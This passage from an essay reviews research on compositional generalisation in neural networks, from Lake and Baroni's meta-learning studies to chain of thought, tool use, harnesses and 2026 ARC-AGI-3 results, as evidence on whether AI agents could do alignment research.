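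Failures at the second level depend on details that should make no difference. On the query with "dax", accuracy was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the language's rules are the same for both colours. Shuffling the study examples raised the accuracy for yellow to 41%.

The third level concerns new rules. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the rule "repeat three times" with "repeat *n* times" and varied *n*. All the rules in training had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or even once, which means leaving it as it is. With either rule, it even failed to copy answers in its study examples. They also trained new networks with different mixtures of rule lengths. One trained without rules of length four could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training had included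 both shorter and longer rules.

Lake and Baroni's condition covers the failures at nine and at one, since the network had practised neither. The network may also have failed at nine because it had learned to stop at eight. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) found that networks trained this way stopped after eight discs with a probability of at least 98%, even when the answer was longer. The first-level failures are harder to explain by a lack of practice, because the network had practised words, rules and lengths of the same kind.

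Nobody has tested people on Goodale and Mascarenhas's new strings. The two researchers strongly suspect that people would do better, and argue that defenders of the method should run the test. Someone who can repeat a colour three times and five times could very likely repeat it four times. But people might well make mistakes on the longer strings, since they got almost a fifth of the original queries wrong.

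### Right parts and wrong wholes

Lake and Baroni used 200 further languages to check their networks during training, and Willkomm and colleagues examined how new these languages were. In 178 of them, the three function words followed a combination of rule forms that had already appeared in training, with different words and colours. Only one language contained a new rule form. A trained network's score of 95.2% on these languages is therefore mostly evidence that it can apply familiar patterns to new words.

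Even so, the network did badly on some of the languages. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) describes one on which it got only 41% of the answers right because it confused the words for "twice" and "thrice". The only study example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but a careful learner could still have separated them, since other examples showed "thrice" by itself.

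The most serious failure concerns chains of rules. Willkomm and colleagues put two function words in the same language, one that swapped the colours on either side of it and one that kept them in order. The network reproduced every study example correctly, including examples that used both words together. They then tested it on a chain of swap, keep and swap. The network got both the inner expression and the outer step right in 98.8% of cases when they were separate queries, but it never got the whole chain right. About 80% of its answers to the whole chain matched the result of three swaps.

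The strings were no longer than those in training, and both rules had familiar forms, so Lake and Baroni's condition does not cover this failure. Anyone who had tested the parts separately would have expected the network to handle them together.

The same network scored 95% on another kind of new rule, which paired a familiar arrangement of words with an output pattern that the network had met only in other arrangements. It could answer these queries by copying the pattern from a study example and substituting new colours. This probably also explains why Lake and Baroni's networks scored over 99% on 26 rules that were absent from training, a result that seemed to favour them. Lake and Baroni applied each of those rules only to single colour words, so the networks never had to feed the result of one rule into another.

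The optimist's claim that networks now recombine well therefore covers at least two abilities: putting new items into a known pattern and chaining known operations. The first is easier, but research needs both. An alignment researcher may replace one benchmark with another in a familiar experiment, but she may also have to filter the data, train a model on what remains and interpret the change in its behaviour. She could do each of these steps competently and still produce an unsound experiment.

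### The dispute over what counts as success

The two sides disagree partly about which standard to judge networks by. Lake and Baroni compare networks with people. Griffiths and colleagues, including Lake, say that networks show compositionality comparable to people's when researchers judge both by the same empirical standards. They still see a gap but think it is smaller than ever. Willkomm and colleagues measure networks against the rules of the language and acknowledge that their results do not refute the comparison with people.

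Goodale and Mascarenhas object to using human performance as the standard, because imitating people's answers, including their mistakes, does not explain systematicity. They add that Lake and Baroni's conclusion was premature even as a claim about behaviour.

The behavioural evidence so far favours the critics. Ten queries from one language were too few to support a general claim of human-like systematicity, and later tests found that the network failed on items similar to those it had originally got right. A weaker claim could still hold if people turned out to fail on the same items, but that would be surprising for the chain of swaps, where the network never gave the right answer.

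Neither side can determine how a network works internally from its answers alone. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network may pass a badly designed test by using a shortcut. It may also fail a good test even though it has structured representations, because another part of the network prevents it from using them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to look inside the network.

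### Small networks and large models

Willkomm and colleagues suggest that large language models may have a similar problem, which the size and variety of their training data could hide. The experiments only weakly support this. Lake and Baroni's network has about 1.4 million parameters and a fixed vocabulary of eight input words and six colours. Its training included no examples of leaving a colour unchanged, whereas a large language model's training data covers most of recorded text and includes many examples of copying, counting and reversing. The network also had to answer without a chain of thought. The results do show that a network can have a high average score on a held-out test and still fail consistently on a close variant, so a high average alone cannot rule out the same problem in a large model.

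Researchers have also tested large models on invented languages by putting the examples in the prompt. They know less about what such a model has seen in training, but the nonsense words at least have new meanings. Lake and Baroni gave their task to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It got 58% right when the examples and queries were ordered from short to long, and 14% when the order was random. The small network's accuracy also depended on the order of its examples.

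*DecompSR* (2025) replaced the English words in spatial reasoning puzzles with nonsense words. On the simplest puzzles, accuracy fell from 99% to 37% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 99% to 51% for o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The models had to work out what the new words meant from parallel stories, without a dictionary, so the drop reflects the difficulty of both decoding the words and solving the puzzle.

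*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reports that language models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones when they had to generalise from sentence form. It presents this as clear evidence that people and models generalise differently.

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) reports that GPT-5, a stronger model released in 2025, translated almost perfectly between invented languages when the grammars were small and the sentences short. Its accuracy dropped sharply as the grammars grew, in some cases to thousands of rules. A person applying thousands of unfamiliar rules would also make mistakes, so the drop may reflect the load on the model's memory and attention more than a lack of systematicity.

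## When networks do combine what they have learned

Lake and Baroni's small network could fit new words into a familiar pattern but failed completely on a chain of three operations it had learned. Larger networks are similarly uneven, handling some sets of new combinations almost perfectly and getting nothing right on others. Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 have identified several conditions that determine which happens.

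### "Faith and Fate"

The best-known pessimistic result for large language models comes from *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's models on tasks that a person can do by following a procedure, such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell to near zero as the problems grew.

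Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers. It became almost perfect on numbers of the lengths in its training data but failed on longer ones. Training it on worked solutions did not fix this. The model was more often right when the training data contained the partial calculations a problem needed, so Dziri and colleagues concluded that it was matching pieces of problems to pieces it had seen. On one problem size absent from training, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one mistake in their working.

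The later studies use other tasks, so they do not show that a network now multiplies by rule without aids, but they do vary conditions that the 2023 tests held fixed.

### What the training has to cover

A combination with new wording can have the same effect as an old one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, using chains of simple functions on six-letter strings. *Sort* puts the letters in alphabetical order, *mode* returns the most frequent letter, *filter* keeps only the vowels, and *shift* moves every letter one place along the alphabet. The table applies three chains to "banana".

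| Chain | After each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sort, mode, filter | aaabnn, a, a | a |
| filter, mode, sort | aaa, a, a | a |
| shift, mode, filter | cbobob, b, nothing | nothing |

When a string's most frequent letter is a vowel, the first two chains both return that vowel, so a network trained on one can answer the other without combining anything. The third chain computes a different function, so a network has to combine the parts to answer it.

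Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some chains of six functions and tested them on others. Networks that gave the final answer directly got 0% right when no test chain shared a function with a training chain, and about 80% when every test chain did. (A table in the same paper gives 4% and 70%.) In another experiment, the functions were random letter substitutions, so each chain had a unique overall effect. Networks that answered directly got 0% even on chains of two functions, while networks that had learned to write out the intermediate results were nearly perfect.

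The effect also appeared in Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, when it had to predict the output of computer programs. Extra training substantially raised its accuracy on programs that did the same job as others in that training, but only slightly on programs whose job was absent from it. Pruthi and colleagues warn that they could not control for every other difference between real programs.

Performance also depends on coverage, the extent to which training shows each function in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have in the test. Accuracy fell for all the networks, including those that wrote out their steps, as functions in the test appeared in positions that were rarer in training.

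*Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (Wold, Charpentier and Simon, 2025) measured a similar condition on a version of SCAN with eight verbs. Each command had two halves, as in "squat twice and crawl left". One verb never appeared in the first half during training but always appeared there in the test. The researchers varied the mix of verbs in the second half and measured that variety as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each verb's share. Eight equally common verbs give 3 bits, four give 2 bits, and a single verb gives 0.

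At 2 bits, the transformer got close to 100% right when all eight verbs appeared in the second half, some more often than others, and around 80% when only four did. At 1 bit it did badly. Doubling the number of different training commands or using a bigger network made no real difference. A network with a built-in rule that treats all verbs alike solved the task at every level, even 0 bits. This supports the classicist's view that a suitable architecture makes systematicity easier to get. But the transformer's results show that an ordinary network can manage without the rule if its training is varied enough, and Wold and colleagues think earlier failures may be due as much to the data as to the design.

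These findings make claims of novelty harder to judge. Suppose a research agent reverses the order of two data-cleaning steps and ends up with the same data. The reordered procedure may not appear in its training data, but the agent's success with it is little evidence that it could handle a procedure with a new effect.

### Writing out the steps

A chain of thought lets a network tackle a long problem as a series of short ones. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested how much this helps with combinations missing from training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to apply operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to strings of symbols. In each experiment, one operation appeared in training only by itself, never in a multi-step example. This resembles the "jump" test on SCAN, which the older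 networks failed.

On nine-step test problems, models that wrote out their steps got 67% to 87% right, depending on the missing operation, while models that gave only the answer got less than 10% right. But on three-step problems, the answer-only models got roughly 39% to 55% right in the reported cases, so they could combine operations to some extent.

What the model writes down also matters. In the successful format, each step recorded the current string and the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%. Without it, the model had to work out from earlier text where it was in the problem. This may partly explain why GPT-3 still failed in 2023 when it wrote out its working, but the models and tasks differ too much to be sure.

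### Practice at combining

Many developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries solutions and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models to combine skills or only brings out combinations they could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models acquire new skills this way by composing old ones. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this finding with an experiment in which the researchers knew all of the model's earlier training data. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems that the original model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

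Other experiments suggest that a model first needs some examples of skills being combined. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on algebra problems with three to five linked parts helped a model that had already seen two-part examples, but not one that had only learned the separate skills. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with the result of Yuan and colleagues. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply chains of four string functions. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3%. Warming up on composed examples before reinforcement learning raised it to about 50%, or 61% when all the functions preserved the string's length. This is probably because reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward when a model almost never produces a correct chain.

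In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with models trained on sequences of operations. They trained both groups on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested them on problems up to length 30. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences, whereas training on sequences improved, or at least preserved, performance on single operations. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to coverage, because a model in the middle of a sequence meets situations that never arise when it performs one operation from a clean start.

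Training on short combinations can also help with longer ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that adding two-part mathematics problems to training raised a small model's accuracy on three-part problems from 40.3% to 69.4%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which models combine given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers and expressions of unfamiliar shapes, but stayed unreliable on some lopsided shapes. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) found that rewarding correct final answers worked better than training models to imitate worked examples, because imitation made them rely too much on common combinations.

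*OMEGA* (2025) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. After reinforcement learning, the models it tested often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that required two of those skills together. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. This last result is the most worrying for alignment research, because practice at combining known methods may not help a model find a new method.

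### Tools and harnesses

The largest improvement comes from letting a model run code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, asked models to recover a hidden formula one term at a time. At each step, the model received the terms found so far and 32 examples, each a row of 0s and 1s with a label. The known terms also affected the labels, so the model had to calculate and remove their effect before it could identify which three of 12 variables made up the next term. A random guess would have a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

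Given 127 known terms, the frontier models Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 each got 3 out of 100 right without code. When they could write and run programs, they got 50 and 49 out of 50. To test whether writing the program was enough, Koplow and colleagues let two smaller models keep a program that had just worked but stopped them from running it. Both scored below 1% on the next term, and three chances to revise their answers didn't help.

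So the decline that Dziri and colleagues saw in 2023 still occurs in much newer models when they work without tools. But developers now routinely give models tools, and a model that can run a program doesn't have to carry out each step of a long calculation itself.

Harnesses extend this from calculation to reading and judgement. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied a harness that keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a language model, and combines the answers. Each copy then gets a short, familiar kind of task even when the whole task is unfamiliar. After training only on short tasks, models in this harness often did nearly as well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without a harness improved less.

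On eight harder benchmarks, the model Qwen3.8-27B averaged 30.5 alone, 46.1 in the harness, and 58.5 in the harness after training on synthetic tasks. But the same harness lowered an older model's average from 22.6 to 15.3, so a model has to be good enough to use it. For the synthetic training, Zhang and colleagues had another AI model, Opus 5.5, study sample tasks related to each benchmark and suggest how to break them down. Finding the right breakdown may take most of the effort in an open research problem.

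### How errors add up

Even a system that combines steps well can fail on a long task because small errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that 100 steps are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a checker repairs 90% of the errors before the next step begins, only one step in a thousand leaves an error, and the chance rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

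| Errors repaired | 100 steps all right | 1,000 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A checker that removes nine errors in ten lets a chain be ten times as long without becoming less reliable. The chance of success still shrinks as the chain grows, because any error the checker misses stays in the work.

It need not shrink towards zero if the checker can go back. Dziri and colleagues give a formula that covers this case. Let e be the chance that a step introduces an error and c the chance that a step puts an earlier error right. If sₙ is the chance that the work is correct after n steps, then

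sₙ = (1 − e)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁),

which settles at c/(c + e). They assumed that c was tiny, since a model that continues from a wrong number will rarely reach the right one by luck. A checker that rereads earlier work makes c larger. If it finds and repairs a standing error only one time in five at each step, then c is 0.2, e is still 0.01, and the work settles at about 95% however long the chain is.

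These figures assume that the checker has some chance of catching each error. If it cannot detect three errors in ten, rereading does not help with those, and the chance that 100 steps contain none of them is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. For 1,000 steps, it is 5%. Such undetectable errors are likely on hard-to-supervise tasks, because a checker trained on human judgement may share human biases.

The error rate per step may also rise with the length of the task. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on single steps solved 91.8% of three-step problems. If its error rate per step had stayed constant, it would have solved about 77% of nine-step problems (0.918³, for three runs of three steps), but it solved only 22%. An agent's success rate on short tasks can therefore be a poor guide to its reliability on long ones.

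### Where the symbols come from

A classicist can reply that these aids work because they supply the symbols that networks lack. The interpreter that runs a model's code is a classical machine in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and Zhang and colleagues call harnesses "a symbolic layer" on top of the language model. If networks reliably combine what they have learned only when they write symbols down and pass them to a computer, then symbols still explain the success, as Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that they would.

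This explains how the code runs, but not how the model came to write the right code. In Koplow and colleagues' experiments, a larger model often ran code only once to solve a problem that took a smaller model several rounds of revision. Both used the same kind of interpreter, so the difference came from the networks.

The reply is weaker for a chain of thought. The written steps are symbols, but the network still has to apply the rules to them. A classical machine would apply a rule the same way anywhere in the chain. Pruthi and colleagues' networks wrote out their steps but still got worse when functions moved to unfamiliar positions. People also depend on outside symbols, and Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves allowed people pencil and paper when they defended human systematicity.

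The classicist may still be right about the explanation, but that doesn't support the second step of the sceptic's argument, which infers from a lack of systematicity that networks generalise poorly beyond their training. The companies plan to use agents that write out their reasoning, run code and work inside a harness. The same model can fail almost every problem without code and solve almost every one with it, so we can't judge what a research agent can do from the bare network alone.

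The sceptic can defend the narrower claim that agents will generalise poorly where their training has not covered the situations that arise partway through a task, or where nothing outside the network can check the work. This limitation matters less for fixing measured failures, where an agent can run its experiments as code, than for judging safety cases, where it has no program that can check whether the conclusion follows.

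## Benchmarks of unfamiliar problems

Testers of frontier models cannot control the training data as Lake and Baroni did, so they try to make the problems unfamiliar. They can alter a known problem and see whether the model still solves it, or write new problems and keep them private.

### Altered problems

Researchers at Apple took the first approach in *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). They turned 100 school arithmetic questions from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.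 Such remarks lowered accuracy by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and by more than 65 points for one small model.

The Apple team concluded that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning. The smaller drops are weak evidence for this, because the baseline comes from only 100 original questions and chance could shift it by several points. The kiwi mistakes are stronger evidence, although pupils also learn to expect every number in a maths question to matter.

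*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), also from Apple, kept the rules of each puzzle the same and made the puzzles longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. The reasoning models of the time solved small puzzles but solved none beyond a certain size, even when the prompt contained the method. Alex Lawsen replied that the longest solutions would not fit into the models' output, that some of the test's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could write a short program to produce the Hanoi moves. The output limit doesn't explain every failure, since a ten-disc solution would have fitted.

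Neither test now marks the limit of what leading models can do. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. Koplow and colleagues found that the collapse on long tasks nearly disappears when models can run code. Altered problems are also weak tests because the originals are public, so a developer can generate the same kind of variation and train on it.

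### Chollet's grid puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet took the second approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. For example, a person who plays a game well after ten rounds has learned more efficiently than someone who needed ten thousand rounds to play equally well.

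Chollet's benchmark, ARC-AGI, is designed to hold prior knowledge constant. Its puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist and that a shape has an inside and an outside. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering earlier puzzles should not help.

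Language models made little progress on it for years. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), recalled that scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The puzzles in the second version, from March 2025, combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of half a minute. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24.03%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%.

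The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives one piece of evidence. The foundation showed Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours in the prompt. But in its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

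Keeping puzzles private protects a benchmark against memorised answers, but much less against practice on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may still be new to the model, but it will closely resemble something the model has practised.

### Games without instructions

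ARC Prize set up a small game studio for the third version, which came out in March 2026. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can use at most five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell, but nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The first level is easy, and later levels are harder mainly because they combine rules the player has already learned.

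ARC Prize also tried to make the games differ from one another. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the studio treated the games as too similar. ARC Prize published 25 relatively easy games and kept 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition. It deliberately gave the private games mostly different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

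The score depends on how many actions the player needs. Thinking is free, as is anything a model computes without touching the game. Let h be the number of actions a typical successful human needed on a level, and a the number the agent needed. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted 1 for the first level, 2 for the second and so on. Unfinished levels score zero. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

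Suppose an agent plays a game with five levels and gets stuck on the last:

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 3.28 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 3.28/15, or about 22%, for a game in which it completed four levels out of five. A second cap prevents fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones. Here it would limit the score to 10/15, or 67%. (The paper's text also limits each level to 115%, whereas its printed formula squares the 1.15 and so allows 132%.)

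Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions scores only 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent finished levels inefficiently or that it failed to finish them. The human standard is also stricter than average human performance, because h comes only from people who completed the level. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. From the public game logs, OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

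### The scores from March to December

At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model on the private games, at 0.5%. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower. An agent could get about 0.5% by finishing only the first level, at human speed, in four of the 55 games. Sol reached 7.8% in July, and on 24 July Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

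In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9% came from a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise the history when it gets long.

ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists 100% for GPT-6.2 and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November, but doesn't name the harness. Faisal reports that the results the foundation announced on 4 December also include scores on the standard harness. Those results show that the high scores depend on the adapters.

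| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

Systems that run offline on limited hardware also improved. The best entry in the year's competition on these games scored 72.56% on private games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used an open model and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Its agents tested guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed and rejected rules. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

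### The harness or the model?

The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, both of which scored below 1%, and found three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. OpenAI then reviewed Sol's games and agreed that the model seemed unintelligent, but blamed much of its confusion on the test software. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. As the record grew, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

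On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% under these conditions. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, Sol scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it uses these settings in its own products.

ARC Prize used a plain harness because a harness can contain its designer's solution to the games, and the score then partly measures the designer's work. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game. This method reached 99% in July, but on the public games. A second model also replayed any game on which the first scored below 80, and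 the better result counted.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his answer to OpenAI, ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. This distinction is sensible, and it permits OpenAI's adapter.

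TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. The objection is right, but the headline goes too far. With the standard harness for both, Astra, the newer model, scored 55 points higher than Sol. With the adapter for both, the gap would have been about 70 points, based on a published scorecard note, quoted by the forum user intenex, which estimated that Sol would have scored about 30%. The adapter added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Both the model and the adapter mattered, but the model mattered more, and the better model also gained more from the adapter.

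Astra's results at different settings fit this picture. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize turned its reasoning setting off. On the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% with reasoning set to low. The low setting may have scored worse because the standard harness discards private reasoning but keeps the visible reply, where the model has to do its thinking when reasoning is off.

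The adapter scores are more relevant to handing alignment research over to AI, since no company would make its research agents forget their reasoning after every step. But the standard harness tests whether a model can select the right things to write down, a skill researchers also need because their colleagues rely on their notes. A model that lacks this skill will be hard to supervise or to replace halfway through a project.

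### Learning a small world

The high scores count against the second step of the sceptic's argument, that networks generalise poorly beyond their training. Lake and Baroni's small network could not reliably combine rules it had just learned. In the private games, later levels require players to combine rules they have just discovered, and leading models now complete nearly all of these levels. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

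Astra did this partly by inventing symbols. In its notes, it made up a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to lengthen one coloured mechanism and shorten another. When ARC Prize also let it write code, it built small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols. Nobody supplied the notation to the network, though a classicist could take it as further evidence that systematic thought needs symbols.

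A sceptic can still question how unfamiliar the games were, because the format had been public since the previews of 2025 and developers could have trained models on thousands of home-made games in the same style. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considers targeted training a plausible factor. If so, the models learned to learn this kind of game, much as Lake and Baroni's network learned to learn small languages. That would make the result narrower but not meaningless, because the private games had different rules, which the models still had to discover.

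Astra is also less efficient than the action counts suggest. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's definition is mainly about experience, and Astra did better than people on that measure. Whether the extra computing matters depends on the work. An agent that uses a lot of computing but few experiments would be very useful in research where each experiment takes a week.

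A larger gap between the games and research is that researchers have to choose their own questions. Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game aren't told the goal, but a designer has set one, made sure that people can find it, and programmed the game to move to the next level when the player reaches it. The rules never change, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An alignment researcher who suspects that a model is deceptive has no such assurances. She has to decide whether deception is the right idea to investigate, what would count as evidence of it, and when to stop. An agent can be excellent at discovering the rules of a game without knowing which research problems are worth studying.

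ARC Prize says its games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not consider Astra a human-level general intelligence. The scores therefore mainly support handing AI the alignment tasks that developers can turn into something like a game, where experiments take few resources and success is easy to recognize.

### What the March scores could not predict

AI scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% in March to Astra's 62.7% less than six months later, under the same kind of conditions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had encouraged readers to see the low score as evidence of a lasting limit by arguing that AI models' reasoning, unlike people's, was tied to their knowledge of a domain.

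Part of the mistake was forgetting that ARC Prize builds each version of its benchmark around tasks that people can do and current models cannot. A successful design therefore produces low scores at launch. Those scores show that a gap exists, but they give almost no indication of how long it will last. Language models did poorly on the first version for more than four years, and then one new kind of model beat it within months.

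The squared score also hid progress, because an agent that improves from very poor play to merely inefficient play gains very little. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games. Understanding a few more rules could therefore raise a score from almost zero to nearly the maximum.

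By the end of July, two ordinary settings had tripled Sol's score on the public games, bringing it within ten points of OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. This gave forecasters better evidence, because it suggested that much of the obstacle was memory. Someone who predicts that AI will remain unable to do some part of alignment research should likewise say what the obstacle is and check whether more memory, tools or practice would remove it.

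ARC Prize is developing a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. These tasks are closer to what sceptics doubt AI can do, and models may well start near zero again. Low scores would show a current weakness, but forecasters would still need other evidence to judge whether it will last months or years.

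## What counts as new in research

ARC Prize's planned test of the "invention gap" will need a way to distinguish inventions from new uses of known ideas. The third step of the sceptic's argument needs the same distinction, because new combinations and inventions both lie beyond the training data.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The best-known classification of new ideas is by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she first separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who proves a known theorem on her own shows as much ability as if nobody had proved it before. Giving a language model the same credit is harder, because someone first has to rule out that it had already encountered the theorem.

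Boden then distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea. The first, combination, joins familiar ideas that nobody had linked, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a fair example from alignment research, since it joined an existing training method to people's judgements of a model's answers.

Exploration means searching a "conceptual space" for things its rules allow but nobody has found. A conceptual space is a style of thinking with its own rules. Chemists explore when they look for new molecules of a known type, and an agent explores when it tries one training recipe after another to make a model less sycophantic.

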